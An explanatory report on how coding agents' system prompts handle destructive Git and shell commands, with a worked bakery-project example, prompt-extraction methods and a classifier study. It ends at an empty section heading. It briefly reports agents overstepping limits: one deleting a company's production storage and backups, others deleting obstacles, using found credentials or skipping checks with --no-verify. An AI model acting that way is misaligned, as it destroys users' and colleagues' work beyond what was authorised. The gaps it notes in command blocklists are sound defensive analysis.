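# Rules on destructive and irreversible commands in coding agent system prompts

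## Coding agents, their system prompts and the Git basics

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands on a software project. Two well-known examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, run in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Someone types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and reports back, sometimes after dozens of steps that nobody looked at. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command its user could run from the terminal. This includes commands that build software, search files, delete a folder or replace a colleague's work on a shared server.

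Vendors try to prevent such accidents partly with written rules in the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's request. A vendor may tell the model not to record changes unless asked, or not to touch a live customer database without permission. Many of the rules concern Git, the program that most software teams use to record and share versions of their code.

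### How a request becomes a command

A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, gives it a list of tools and runs them on its behalf. To request a command, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) prints the definition of Codex CLI's shell tool, which takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either writes another tool call or returns control to the user with a plain message.

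Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which the user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first calls Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, to run the test suite, and the output lists three failures. It then uses a reading tool to open the file and its tests. In the third round it edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth round it reports the fix in a sentence and calls no tool, so the loop stops.

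A rule in the system prompt makes the model less likely to write a forbidden command, but it can't stop the command from running once the model has written it. Firmer protection has to come from the harness, which can prompt the user for permission or run an automated check before executing the command. A refusal doesn't end the session. According to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message in place of the command's output, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

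Codex CLI resends the whole conversation with every request because it keeps its requests stateless, meaning the server needs no stored record of earlier ones. Bolin points out that each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The vendor's rules therefore appear at the start of every request.

Instructions that the user types during a session are more easily lost. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per request, and when a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a project file that Claude Code loads in every session. A model can also stop following an instruction that is still in the window. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), a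 technical report on the open-source agent OpenDev, calls this "instruction fade-out". OpenDev counters it by inserting reminders into the conversation close to the decision they concern, so that the model relies less on a prompt it received hours earlier.

### One product, many prompts

The harness assembles the system prompt from several parts. For Codex CLI, Bolin describes a list of items, each with a role that determines its weight. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. Codex CLI supplies a main instruction text, which differs from model to model, and a definition for every tool. It adds a developer message that describes the sandbox (an enforced limit on the files and networks the agent's commands can reach) and specifies when to ask the user for permission. Any instructions the user has saved in files come next, then a note giving the current folder and shell,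 and finally the user's request.

Claude Code has far more parts. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a public tracker kept by Piebald, which makes its own developer tool, listed 515 separate strings as of version 2.1.186 (June 22, 2026). Claude Code includes some of them only under certain settings or in certain environments. Every built-in tool has a description, and the one for Bash is long and includes a good deal of guidance on Git. A slash command, which is a shortcut the user types, such as /security-review, has its own instructions. So does a sub-agent, which is another instance of the model that the main agent starts for one part of a job. Small background tasks, such as giving the session a title, also have prompts.

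The strings vary widely in length. Piebald counts 575 tokens, the word fragments that models process, in the prompt for the sub-agent that explores a codebase. The two-part prompt for the security monitor, a model that reviews an unattended agent's actions before it takes them, totals 16,651 tokens. The 515 strings are not all rules, since many are reference material, such as manuals for programming with Anthropic's interface in C#, Go and PHP.

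A particular rule could therefore be in any of several pieces, and it reaches only the instances of the model that receive that piece. Bui explains that sub-agents in OpenDev, for example, run on their own prompts and start with an empty conversation history, so a rule that appears only in the main agent's prompt would not reach them. OpenDev restricts sub-agents in another way, by giving each one a limited list of tools.

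### How outsiders know the texts

OpenAI released Codex CLI in April 2025 under an open-source licence, so Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, could quote the opening of its main prompt straight away. A public repository is the best source for a prompt because the text comes from the vendor, is dated, and anyone can look up earlier versions.

Bolin notes that OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, which ranks highest, while the Codex program on the user's machine supplies the instructions and tools. OpenAI could therefore add a rule that the Codex repository doesn't show. A user can also replace the main instructions through a configuration file, so the published text may not be the text in use on a given machine. And a prompt is evidence of what the vendor told the model, which may differ from how the product works. For example, the 2025 prompt described the agent's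 surroundings as "a sandboxed, git-backed workspace", but when Willison looked for the sandbox in the code, he found one for macOS and no sign of one for other systems.

Anthropic has not released Claude Code as open source and does not publish its prompts, but the program that users install contains much of the prompt text. Piebald runs a script on each new release to extract the strings from the compiled code, and therefore guarantees that they are exactly what Claude Code uses. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, ran the program instead, because the strings are full of blanks that Claude Code fills in only when it starts. He modified the program to log everything it sent to Anthropic's servers, started it with the word "hello", and saved the system prompt, the tool definitions and the text that Claude Code adds to the user's first message. Old versions do not start once a newer one is out,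 so he removed the version check. He could then record releases from 1.0.0 to 1.0.67 and compare any two line by line.

Strings from the compiled code include text that a given user's sessions may never load, and they don't show which settings switch a passage on. Some are also incomplete. Piebald lists three parts of the /code-review command at zero tokens, next to descriptions of what those parts instruct the model to do. A recording shows what the program sent, but only for one session under one set of conditions. A session containing only "hello", for example, starts no sub-agent and uses no slash command. Neither method shows what happens on Anthropic's servers. Zechner noticed that Claude Code balked at changing a project's licence file from one open-source licence to another, and suspected that Anthropic enforced this on its servers.

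Leaked copies are weaker evidence. Some products keep their prompts on the vendor's servers, so the only copies in circulation may come from people who asked the model to repeat its instructions. The model can shorten, reword or invent text in its answer. The person who posts it often omits the version number and may have used unusual settings. Two independently obtained copies that match word for word are much better evidence than one, because a model would rarely invent the same sentence twice. A single undated copy shows little more than that some such text was probably in use.

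None of the sources gives the vendor's reasons for a change. Zechner compared versions and found that Anthropic had deleted an instruction to explain any non-trivial shell command before running it. He joked that nobody needs to know what the commands do, then guessed that the company wanted to reduce the load on its servers.

A rule that seems to be missing from a system prompt is easy to misread, because it may appear elsewhere in the prompt. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares version 1.x with version 2.0, which Anthropic launched in September 2025. The line "NEVER commit changes unless explicitly asked" is gone from the general advice on tasks in 2.0, but nearly the same sentence appears at the end of a new block, the Git Safety Protocol. Someone who read only the general advice would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had dropped the ban. The comparison suggests that Anthropic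 cut lines from the general advice because training had made them unnecessary. That may be right for some of the other lines, but it seems unlikely for this one, since the rule is still in the prompt.

A rule can also be missing from a copy of the prompt because of the user's settings. Anthropic says that turning off Claude Code's includeGitInstructions setting removes the built-in instructions on commits and pull requests (requests to merge one's changes into a shared project). A recording made with the setting off would lack those rules even though the product ships with them. In other cases, the collector has not yet reached the text. Piebald raised its list from 350 strings to 515 on June 12, 2026 by covering more of the program, so a search of the tracker on June 11 could have missed a passage that was already in the program. A copy that contains a rule is good evidence that the version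 in question shipped with it, but a rule's absence is evidence about the product only if the copy is complete and someone has checked the other places where the rule could appear.

### Git in one small project

Suppose a programmer named Maya is building a website for a bakery. Her folder holds two files, index.html for the page and prices.csv for the price list. Git calls the copies she edits on disk the working tree. It keeps a database of earlier versions in a hidden folder next to them.

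Changing a price in prices.csv alters only the working tree. To record the change, Maya first stages it with `git add`, which marks the file's current version for the next snapshot. She then runs `git commit`. Git's handbook compares a commit to a picture of what all the files look like at that moment. Each commit gets a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents, and people usually quote only the first seven characters or so. According to the handbook, commits are very hard to lose once made, but uncommitted changes can be lost, as in any version control system.

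The folder can also contain files that Git doesn't track. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository* defines tracked files as those that were in the last snapshot or are newly staged. If Maya creates notes.txt and never stages it, the file is untracked and Git's database has no copy of it. Her notes and her price change are both uncommitted work.

After three commits the history looks like this, with invented identifiers:

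```
e9d3c88 <--- 7b02e15 <--- c41f9aa   (main)
first page   price list   opening hours
```

The arrows run backwards because each commit stores a pointer to the one before it. The label "main" is a branch. Git's *Branches in a Nutshell* defines a branch as a lightweight movable pointer to a commit, so creating one doesn't copy the project. When Maya commits again, main moves forward to the new commit. If she wants to try a redesign, she can create a second branch at c41f9aa and add commits there without moving main. Git uses another marker, HEAD, to track where she is currently working.

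So far everything has happened on Maya's computer. To work with her colleague Tom, she adds a remote, which is a copy of the repository stored somewhere else, usually on a hosting service such as GitHub. `git push` sends her commits to the remote and moves the branch there to match hers. Tom clones the remote to get the files and their whole committed history, and later fetches any new commits Maya pushes. Pushing doesn't send uncommitted work, so if Maya's laptop breaks, Tom has every commit she pushed but not her new price or her notes.

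Teams often want a check before a commit goes through, and Git provides hooks for this: scripts that it runs automatically at set points. Maya might install a pre-commit hook that tests whether every line of prices.csv contains a valid number. If the script reports failure, Git abandons the commit. Git's chapter on hooks adds a detail that matters to teams, which is that cloning does not copy them, so Tom's machine won't run Maya's check unless he installs it himself. A team that wants to enforce a policy on everyone needs a hook on the server, where it can reject a push. (Claude Code has a feature of its own under the same name, which can block an agent's tool calls. A Git hook belongs to the repository and runs no matter who types the command.)

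The last piece is the reflog. Branches are movable, and they can move backwards as well as forwards. Say that main goes back from c41f9aa to 7b02e15. The commit with the opening hours still exists in Maya's database, but no branch leads to it any more, and the ordinary history no longer lists it. Git has meanwhile kept a log of every position the branch has held, and `git reflog main` prints it, newest first:

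```
7b02e15 main@{0}: reset: moving to 7b02e15
c41f9aa main@{1}: commit: opening hours
7b02e15 main@{2}: commit: price list
e9d3c88 main@{3}: commit (initial): first page
```

The second line contains the identifier she needs, c41f9aa. If she creates a new branch at that commit, she gets the opening hours back. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* describes the same method and says that finding the identifier is the hard part, since nobody memorises identifiers.

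Maya's reflog is local. It records only what happened in her copy, and Tom gets none of it when he clones. Its entries also expire. According to Git's manual page, an entry for a commit that has dropped off its branch expires after 30 days by default, because the branch's current tip no longer leads to it. The often-quoted limit of 90 days, which Wizard Zines' *the reflog* gives, doesn't apply to such entries. Once the entry expires, Git's routine clean-up can delete the commit itself. The reflog also lists only commits. The price that Maya changed this morning and never committed does not appear in it, so if something overwrites prices.csv, she can't use the reflog to get the new price back.

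## What vendors mean by destructive and irreversible

Vendors use "destructive", "irreversible" and "risky" loosely, often for the same commands. These words cover four separate properties. An action may destroy data (by deleting, overwriting or discarding it), be hard to undo with the means available, change a system that other people depend on, or be visible to other people. Deleting a live customer database usually has all four, but most commands an agent runs have at most two.

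### Four properties in one small project

Maya's bakery website is enough to pull the four apart.

| Action | Destroys data | Hard to undo | Changes a shared system | Visible to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete a local branch | Yes, the label | Not for about 30 days | No | No |
| Delete an untracked file | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send a chat message | No | Yes, once someone reads it | No | Yes |
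| Downgrade a package on her laptop | Little or none | Depends on her records | No | No |
| Loosen permissions on the team's server | No | Usually not | Yes | Often not |

A deleted Git branch can often be recovered, but only for a limited time. Suppose Maya made two commits on a branch called redesign, and an agent deletes it with `git branch -D redesign`. Git removes the branch's label and reflog but keeps the commits in its database. Because Maya worked on that branch, HEAD's reflog still lists the commits, and she can recover them from there. If the agent doesn't mention the deletion and she doesn't think about the redesign again for two months, the commits may be gone.

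Her untracked notes.txt is a smaller thing, but an agent can permanently delete it, because Git has no copy and `rm` doesn't move files to the trash.

A message, by contrast, can be irreversible without destroying anything. If the agent posts in the team's chat that the new site goes live at noon, Maya can delete the post after Tom reads it, but he will still know what it said and may already have told customers.

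Package changes are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. A package is code written by other people that a project downloads and uses. If an agent replaces version 4 of a package with version 3 to silence an error, Maya can usually reinstall version 4. Undoing the change is harder if the installer also changed a dozen other packages to make them compatible and Git has no record of the earlier versions, because she then has to work out which combination used to work.

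Whether an action changes a shared system is also separate from whether other people can see it. An agent that loosens access permissions on the team's server changes something everyone relies on, perhaps without anybody seeing it happen. The chat message is visible to everyone but doesn't change any system.

Whether Maya can undo a command depends on what she has committed, what she has backed up and how soon she finds out, so the command's name alone isn't enough to tell.

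### Claude Code's "Executing actions with care"

Anthropic put these ideas into a section of Claude Code's system prompt headed "Executing actions with care", whose wording is known from copies. A bilingual Chinese and English copy, *Executing actions with care*, carries the version number 2.1.32. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt* reproduces a whole session's prompt and lists the model as Sonnet 4.6, which dates it to early 2026. Two undated copies, *Executing Actions with Care* and CodeDocs Vault's *Prompts and Guardrails (verbatim)*, both cite a source file called constants/prompts.ts, so they may have a common origin and count as one piece of evidence. The copies agree closely, except on one item about uploads.

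The section begins with two tests, the "reversibility and blast radius" of an action. Blast radius means how much, and how many people, an action can affect if it is wrong. The model may freely take local, reversible actions, such as editing files and running tests in Anthropic's examples. It should check with the user before anything that is hard to reverse, affects shared systems, or is otherwise risky or destructive. The website *Executing Actions with Care* draws this as a two-by-two grid in which the model may act freely only in the local and reversible square. The grid leaves out the last part of Anthropic's condition, under which the model should also check before a destructive action that is local and recoverable, such as deleting Maya's redesign branch.

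Editing files is an odd example of a reversible action, because an agent that edits prices.csv can overwrite Maya's uncommitted change to a price. Anthropic lists overwriting uncommitted changes among the risky actions further down, so the model has to notice that the general permission to edit doesn't cover some edits. Running tests can also do damage if a test connects to the live database. In an engineering post on why agents take dangerous actions, Anthropic describes such cases as honest mistakes in which the agent assumes that a shared resource exists only for testing, or that someone else's branch is its own. A model can apply both criteria correctly and still take a dangerous action because it is mistaken about what the action affects.

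Anthropic justifies the rule on the grounds that a pause to confirm does little harm, while an unwanted action can do a great deal. As a formula, the agent should ask when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the user would object, L is the loss if the agent wrongly goes ahead, and c is the loss from the interruption. If Maya would need three hours to rewrite her notes and one minute to answer a question, the agent should ask whenever the chance that she would object is above 1 in 180. L can be far larger than three hours. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) cites a registry entry on an agent that deleted the production storage and volume-level backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds.

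The weak point is c, because it depends on how soon the user answers. A pause is short if Maya is at the keyboard, but if the agent stops at eleven at night and she answers at eight, it loses nine hours. Anthropic seems to have taken this into account for some sessions. In July 2026, a frustrated Claude Code user, Milco, published *Proceed Without Asking*, which quotes a paragraph Milco found in the program file. In that paragraph, Anthropic tells the model that the user isn't watching and cannot answer questions, then adds: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The model should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco reported that Claude Code adds the paragraph to the prompt only under certain conditions, which Milco couldn't identify. It appeared on Milco's personal machine, while the agent on a work account denied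 having it.

Milco had been watching in real time, so the paragraph's premise was false. Milco also rejected the inference from it: "Reversibility confers no mandate." That seems right, because reversibility limits the harm if the user didn't want an action, but it isn't evidence that they did. The paragraph also leaves a gap where the four properties don't coincide. A chat message is irreversible but not destructive, so the permission to proceed doesn't cover it, and the instruction to stop covers it only if the model treats the message as a change of scope. The longer section explicitly covers messages.

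### The lists of risky actions

Anthropic follows the two tests with three lists of actions that call for confirmation:

- Under destructive operations it puts deleting files or branches, `rm -rf` (which deletes a folder and everything in it), killing processes, dropping database tables and overwriting uncommitted changes.
- Under hard-to-reverse operations it puts a force push, which can replace colleagues' commits on the server, and `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work. Amending published commits, removing or downgrading packages, and changing CI/CD pipelines (the automated systems that test and release code) are here as well.
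- Under actions that others can see or that affect shared state it puts pushing code, opening or closing pull requests and issues or commenting on them, sending messages, posting to outside services, and changing shared infrastructure or permissions.

The sorting is rough. `git reset --hard` and overwriting uncommitted changes cause the same loss but appear under different headings. Killing a process deletes nothing from the disk, though it may lose unsaved data. A pipeline is usually a text file that anyone on the team can change back, but it may release a broken version to customers before they do. Anthropic also groups actions that others can see with actions that affect shared systems. This doesn't matter much within this prompt, because the model should respond to every item by asking.

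How an action is classified matters more in a product that treats the categories differently, because a wrong classification changes what happens to the user's files. Beno describes a policy engine that checks an agent's actions against separate rules, each with a recommended response. The engine blocks permanent deletion, discarding local changes, force pushes and messages to other people. It asks the user before a deployment to production or a rewrite of Git history, and it allows moving a file to the trash.

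Beno's rules also define permanent deletion differently. They count `rm` on any path, including node_modules, a folder of downloaded packages that a programmer can fetch again in a minute or two. The rules classify a deletion by its method, regardless of the value of the contents. A checker can identify the method from the command itself, but it would need information about the project to determine whether the files could be replaced. Beno also instructs the checking models to classify a destructive operation as destructive even when the user has permitted it. The engine separately determines how to handle the operation, including whether the agent may carry it out.

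### Obstacles and shortcuts

After the lists, Anthropic warns the model not to use a destructive action as a shortcut when something blocks its work. If a check fails, the model should look for the cause rather than bypass the check with `--no-verify`, a flag that makes Git skip some of its hooks. It should investigate unfamiliar files, branches or settings before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. It should typically resolve merge conflicts rather than discard one side's changes. If it finds a lock file, it should find out which process holds it.

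A program creates a lock file to signal that it is using something and that others should wait. The file is tiny, often empty, and sits on the user's own machine, so deleting it looks trivial if judged only by reversibility and blast radius. But if an agent removes the lock while another Git command is still writing, two programs may change the same records at once. The warning about shortcuts therefore covers a case the two opening tests could miss, an action whose direct effect is small but whose purpose is to remove a safeguard.

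Anthropic's engineering post calls the failure behind this warning overeager behaviour. The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes a step the user wouldn't approve, such as deleting something it judged to be in the way or using a credential it found. Anthropic says this is tricky to catch because the action looks like reasonable problem-solving.

In the early-2026 copy of its prompt, Anthropic tells a blocked model not to force its way through, and to consider other approaches or asking the user. In the version that CodeDocs Vault reproduces, the model should diagnose the failure first and ask the user only when "genuinely stuck after investigation". That version also contains the advice "when in doubt, ask before acting". A model blocked by a lock file therefore has to judge whether it is merely stuck, and should investigate first, or is in doubt about a risk, and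 should ask before acting.

### Changes during 2026

Version 2.1.32 and the Sonnet 4.6 copy have only the three lists, while the two copies from the source file add one item on uploading content to outside web tools, such as diagram renderers and pastebins (sites for sharing text). Anthropic tells the model that such an upload publishes the content, and that other services may cache or index it even if someone later deletes it. The item was probably added later, though the two copies that include it are undated. It fits the four-way distinction well, because an upload can be impossible to take back even though it destroys nothing.

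By version 2.1.186 (June 22, 2026), Claude Code contained a long and a short version of the guidance. Piebald lists the long version at 590 tokens and the short one at 85, and describes the latter as a brief form that separates safe investigation from hard-to-reverse actions. At perhaps sixty words, the short version has no room for the three lists. The tracker's index doesn't show which sessions receive which version.

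A month later, on July 24, 2026, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff published *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, which reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Shihipar writes that early versions needed particularly strong guidance to avoid worst cases "such as deleting files", and that newer models have better judgement. The post doesn't establish whether the section on risky actions, "Executing actions with care", was removed, or whether the 85-token fragment replaced it for the newer models. It doesn't mention that section, and its example of a discarded rule concerns code comments.

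The company also reports no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Such evaluations normally measure whether the agent's code works, and an agent could pass them all while deleting a few files it should have kept. The claim therefore supports cutting advice on style more than cutting advice on deletion.

### Principles and lists

"Consider the reversibility and blast radius of actions" is a general principle. The Git Safety Protocol in Claude Code 2.0 is closer to a list of commands, such as a force push or a hard reset, that the agent must not run unless the user asks. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* concludes that the release as a whole moved from rigid rules toward guidelines and relied more on the model, which would make the Git rules an exception.

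A list leaves little to interpret. The model can compare the command it is about to write with the names in the rule, a user can tell at once whether the agent broke the rule, and a programmer can turn it into an automatic check. But a list can miss other ways of doing the same thing. A ban on `rm` doesn't cover `find -delete`, `git clean -f`, `truncate -s 0` (which empties a file but keeps it) or a line of Python that removes a folder, all of which Beno counts as permanent deletion. A ban on pushing with `--force` doesn't cover putting a plus sign before the branch name, which has the same effect. Lists can also catch harmless commands, such as one that writes the words "rm -rf" into a notes file.

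A principle covers all of these, including tools that didn't exist when the vendor wrote it. CodeDocs Vault praises "Executing actions with care" because the model has to consider whether it can reverse an action, who will see it and what the user authorised, instead of looking for a rule that permits it. But the model must then supply the facts and the judgement, and its judgement is least reliable in the cases Anthropic's engineers describe, when it has misread what it is touching or is pushing too hard to finish the task. Users also can't easily check compliance, because an agent that deletes a branch and reports that it considered the action reversible may well have followed the principle.

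Anthropic's section combines the two, stating a principle and then listing examples. Since mid-2026 the company has argued against that combination for its newest models. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Shihipar as saying that examples tend to constrain the new models, which are more imaginative than the examples, and that Anthropic now tries to steer them with context rather than flat prohibitions. Willison, who interviewed the Claude Code team in July 2026, noted that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for Fable 5 or even Opus 4.8. Shihipar does leave room for strictness in his post, where he advises against overconstraining skills (instruction files that the agent loads when needed) "except in highly important areas", which would presumably include deleting a customer's data.

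The best data on wording come from Beno's November 2026 study, in which more detailed definitions worked better. Beno tested classifiers, separate models that judge each proposed action before it runs, on 2,643 invented tool calls. The classifiers got either a one-sentence definition of each rule or the definition plus examples and counterexamples. For the rule on discarding uncommitted changes, `git clean -f` counts, but the dry run `git clean -n` doesn't, and neither does an ordinary switch between branches, because Git refuses to overwrite modified files. On calls held back for testing, the fuller text raised the detection rate of one classifier, Jev 1.14, from 89.3% to 98.2%, and its false alarms fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. Catching more violations usually means raising more false alarms, so an improvement in both suggests that the short definitions had left the boundary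 unclear.

The interruptions were so frequent because the test checked every action against 23 rules, and each check could produce a false match. With one-sentence definitions, Jev wrongly matched a rule about 2.5% of the time. If those errors were independent and equally likely in every check, about 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one false alarm. The measured rate was lower, presumably because the errors clustered on the same actions.

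Beno then replaced the command names in the examples with general descriptions of what the commands do. The ten strongest classifiers lost at most half a percentage point of detection, while six weaker ones lost between 2 and 10 points. Three strong classifiers also kept their gains when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary prose. The examples helped the strong models by showing the limits of the rule, rather than by explaining what the commands did.

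There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. Language models wrote both the synthetic tool calls and their labels. Beno acknowledges that the labels followed the fuller boundaries, so the study sometimes marked a classifier wrong for a narrower reading that the one-sentence definition allowed. Beno works for Agent Approve, the vendor of the policy engine, and chose Jev as its main classifier. Also, a classifier judges one action at a time and, unlike an agent, has no task of its own to finish. Better recognition of a forbidden command therefore doesn't establish that an agent with the same text would refrain from writing it.

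Anthropic's advice and Beno's results conflict less than they seem to. Shihipar objects to examples that narrow what a model will try, which is a real drawback when the model is designing something but much less of one when it is deciding whether to delete a branch. Beno's test without command names suggests that, for strong classifiers at least, a vendor could leave the names out of the examples as long as the boundaries stay. Beno's figures are evidence against the bare one-line rule, under which even a classifier that detected nearly nine in ten hazards interrupted almost a third of harmless actions.

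## Git commands that discard work or rewrite shared history

Git commands do lasting damage mainly when they remove work that was never committed. Maya's bakery project illustrates this when it is half-finished, as projects usually are when an agent starts working on them.

### One project and several ways to lose work

Maya and Tom now share a branch called spring-menu. Both started from commit c41f9aa. Tom has since added a list of allergens and pushed it to the server. Maya has made two commits of her own, for a photo gallery and a contact form, and hasn't pushed them yet:

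```
server:  c41f9aa <--- f6a90d1                 (Tom: allergens)
Maya:    c41f9aa <--- 2be7704 <--- 90ac1d5    (Maya: gallery, form)
```

She has also edited two files since her last commit. She staged a new headline in index.html with `git add`, but she hasn't staged the new prices in prices.csv. Her file notes.txt is untracked.

The table shows what each command removes. A stash, in the sixth row, holds uncommitted edits that `git stash` has set aside to leave the working tree temporarily clean.

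| Command | What it removes | What Maya can get back, and how |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `git reset --hard` | Both edits | The headline, with `git fsck --lost-found`. Not the prices. |
| `git reset --hard origin/spring-menu` | Both edits, and her two commits from the branch | The commits, from the reflog, for about 30 days. The edits as in the first row. |
| `git checkout .` or `git restore .` | The new prices | Nothing through Git. The staged headline stays in place. |
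| `git clean -f` | notes.txt | Nothing through Git. |
| `git branch -D spring-menu`, after switching to another branch | The branch's label and its reflog | Both commits, from HEAD's reflog, for about 30 days. |
| `git stash drop`, after stashing both edits | Both edits | Usually both, for about two weeks, with the identifier Git prints when it drops them. |
| `git push --force` | Tom's commit, from the branch on the server | Tom's commit, from his laptop or any other copy that has it. |

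The headline survives a hard reset because `git add` had already copied the file into Git's database. Nothing points to that copy after the reset, but `git fsck --lost-found` looks for unreferenced objects and writes them to a folder. The recovered files are named only by their identifiers, so Maya has to open them to find the right one. She should recover the file soon, because by default Git's routine clean-up can delete unreferenced objects once they are two weeks old. The new prices were never copied into the database, so she will have to retype them unless her text editor keeps a history or she has a backup.

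`git checkout .` replaces every modified file in the current folder with its last staged or committed version, without asking for confirmation. It is easy to underestimate because programmers mostly use `git checkout` to switch branches, which doesn't overwrite modified files.

The `-x` option makes `git clean` more destructive than the form in the table, because it also deletes files that the project tells Git to ignore. These are often disposable files left over from building the program, but they tend to include a `.env` file, which holds passwords and access keys. Programmers deliberately keep that file out of Git, so the deleted copy may be the only one.

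The force push is the only command here that harms someone else. If Maya's agent runs an ordinary `git push`, Git rejects it because the server has a commit that her copy lacks. With `--force`, the server's branch moves to 90ac1d5 and Tom's allergen list disappears from it. Tom still has the commit on his laptop, but he has to notice that it's gone from the server. If he updates with `git pull --rebase`, Git can treat the missing commit as deliberately dropped and remove it from his branch too, leaving it reachable only through his local reflog. If he had typed the list into the hosting service's web editor, there might be no copy on any laptop.

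A safer variant, `--force-with-lease`, blocks the push if the server's branch has changed since Maya's copy last checked it. It would have saved Tom's commit here. But some editors fetch new commits in the background, and then the check passes even though Maya hasn't seen Tom's commit.

Most of these commands also have ordinary uses. Programmers often force-push their own branches after tidying the history, and they use `git clean` to remove leftover build files. So a vendor can't simply ban the commands and has to tell the model when not to use them.

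### The history of the Git Safety Protocol

*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* reports that the Git section of the version 1.x prompt contained only one prohibition, on updating the Git configuration. Nothing in that section prohibited commands that discard work, such as `git reset --hard`. The ban on unrequested commits was elsewhere in the prompt.

The rule on configuration matters because Git's settings determine whose name appears on a commit and turn some protections on and off. For example, `git clean` normally requires `-f` to delete files, but setting `clean.requireForce` to false removes that requirement.

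Version 2.0 (September 2025) replaced the single line with the Git Safety Protocol. Anthropic now told the model never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them, and never to force-push to main or master, the usual names for a project's principal branch. The protocol also covers commits, amending and Git hooks. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* comments that the new lines read like responses to real incidents from 1.x. That's plausible, given how specific they are, but the comparison doesn't identify an incident, and Anthropic could also have found the problem in its own tests.

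The next known text is about six months newer. david-crespo (2026) extracted the Git block from version 2.1.69 and posted it on March 5 as *Claude Code Default Git Instructions*. This version replaces the general ban with a list of six commands: `push --force`, `reset --hard`, `checkout .`, `restore .`, `clean -f` and `branch -D`. The model may still run them only if the user explicitly asks. Anthropic also gives the model a reason: "Taking unauthorized destructive actions is unhelpful and can result in lost work".

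Five of the six commands act only on the user's own machine. In version 2.1.69, the instructions for the slash command /commit-push-pr still use a more general wording, whose only examples are a force push and a hard reset. That is probably the older wording, in which case Anthropic added four commands, all local. They include the ones in the table that destroy work Maya can't recover through Git. Without the longer list, a model that checks only for harm to other people's work might well treat `git restore .` as harmless, because it affects only Maya's.

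The new wording also lost something. In the general version the examples come with "like" and "etc", so the model can tell that other commands count too. The list of six has neither word, and a model could read it as complete. Here are some commands that it leaves out:

- `git stash drop` removes both of Maya's edits if she has stashed them.
- `git restore prices.csv` does to one file what `git restore .` does to the whole folder. This is probably the form an agent uses most, because it is the obvious way to undo a bad edit.
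- `git push origin --delete spring-menu` deletes the shared branch from the server, along with the label that leads to Tom's commit.
- `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`, followed by `git gc --prune=now`, permanently deletes the leftovers that Maya would need for most of the recoveries in the table. An agent might run the pair after a request to make the repository smaller.

Lists usually have this weakness, though the stated reason may partly make up for it. The aim of avoiding lost work gives a model grounds to treat a dropped stash like a hard reset. By then, Claude Code's prompt also had the broader section on risky actions, which covers overwriting uncommitted changes by any means. Neither helps someone who wants to enforce the rule automatically, because an automatic check can't match a command against a reason.

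Anthropic's clause opens with a prohibition, "NEVER", but ends with the advice that "it's best to ONLY run these commands when given direct instructions". This makes it milder than its capital letters suggest, though the difference probably doesn't matter much because both parts have the same exception.

### Force-pushing to main

Only one of the protocol's clauses on destructive commands has no exception: "NEVER run force push to main/master, warn the user if they request it". The agent may run any other destructive Git command if the user requests it, but a request for this one only triggers a warning.

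The clause doesn't make clear what the model should do after warning the user. Read strictly, it tells the model to refuse, and read more loosely, it lets the model go ahead if the user insists. The strict reading fits the grammar better, since "never" has no "unless" attached. The looser one fits how people work, because a user who repeats the request after a warning has plainly made a decision. The comparison of versions 1.x and 2.0 prints the clause without the instruction to warn. That may be a shortened quotation, so it isn't good evidence that Anthropic added the warning later.

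The extra strictness for main makes sense because a mistake there can affect more people. On most teams everyone starts new work from main, and many teams release the product from it automatically. Dropping a commit from spring-menu inconveniences Tom, but if an agent drops the same commit from main, a dozen people may build on a history without it before anyone notices.

Still, the clause depends on the branch's name, which is only a rough guide to who uses the branch. A team whose primary branch is called develop or trunk gets the weaker protection. So does Tom in the example, because spring-menu is a shared branch with an ordinary name. The clause can also be too strict. A programmer working alone may have a good reason to force-push to main, such as removing a password she just committed by mistake. She gets a warning, and on the strict reading a refusal, even though she has no colleagues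 who could be affected.

Server-side rules protect the main branch better than a prompt does. Hosting services such as GitHub can reject force pushes to chosen branches, regardless of what commands the model writes.

### Three texts in one release

david-crespo found not one Safety Protocol in version 2.1.69 but three. The default block, with the six commands, is in the prompt unless the user has turned off the includeGitInstructions setting. The slash command /commit-push-pr, which commits, pushes and opens a pull request in one go, has its own protocol with the general wording. The slash command /commit has a third, which doesn't mention destructive commands at all. It does forbid updating the configuration, and it tells the model not to use Git commands that wait for interactive input.

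This is probably harmless in an ordinary session, since the default block should also be present and its rules are the strictest. If a user has turned the setting off, plain requests come with no Git protocol. The slash commands probably keep their own text, because it belongs to them rather than to the default block, so /commit-push-pr would still come with a ban on force-pushing to main. People turn the setting off to save space or to write their own Git rules, and they may not realise that this also removes the clause about lost work.

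The three texts also suggest that Anthropic maintains these prompts separately. Someone rewrote the clause in the default block but didn't make the same change in the slash command.

### Codex and the user's own edits

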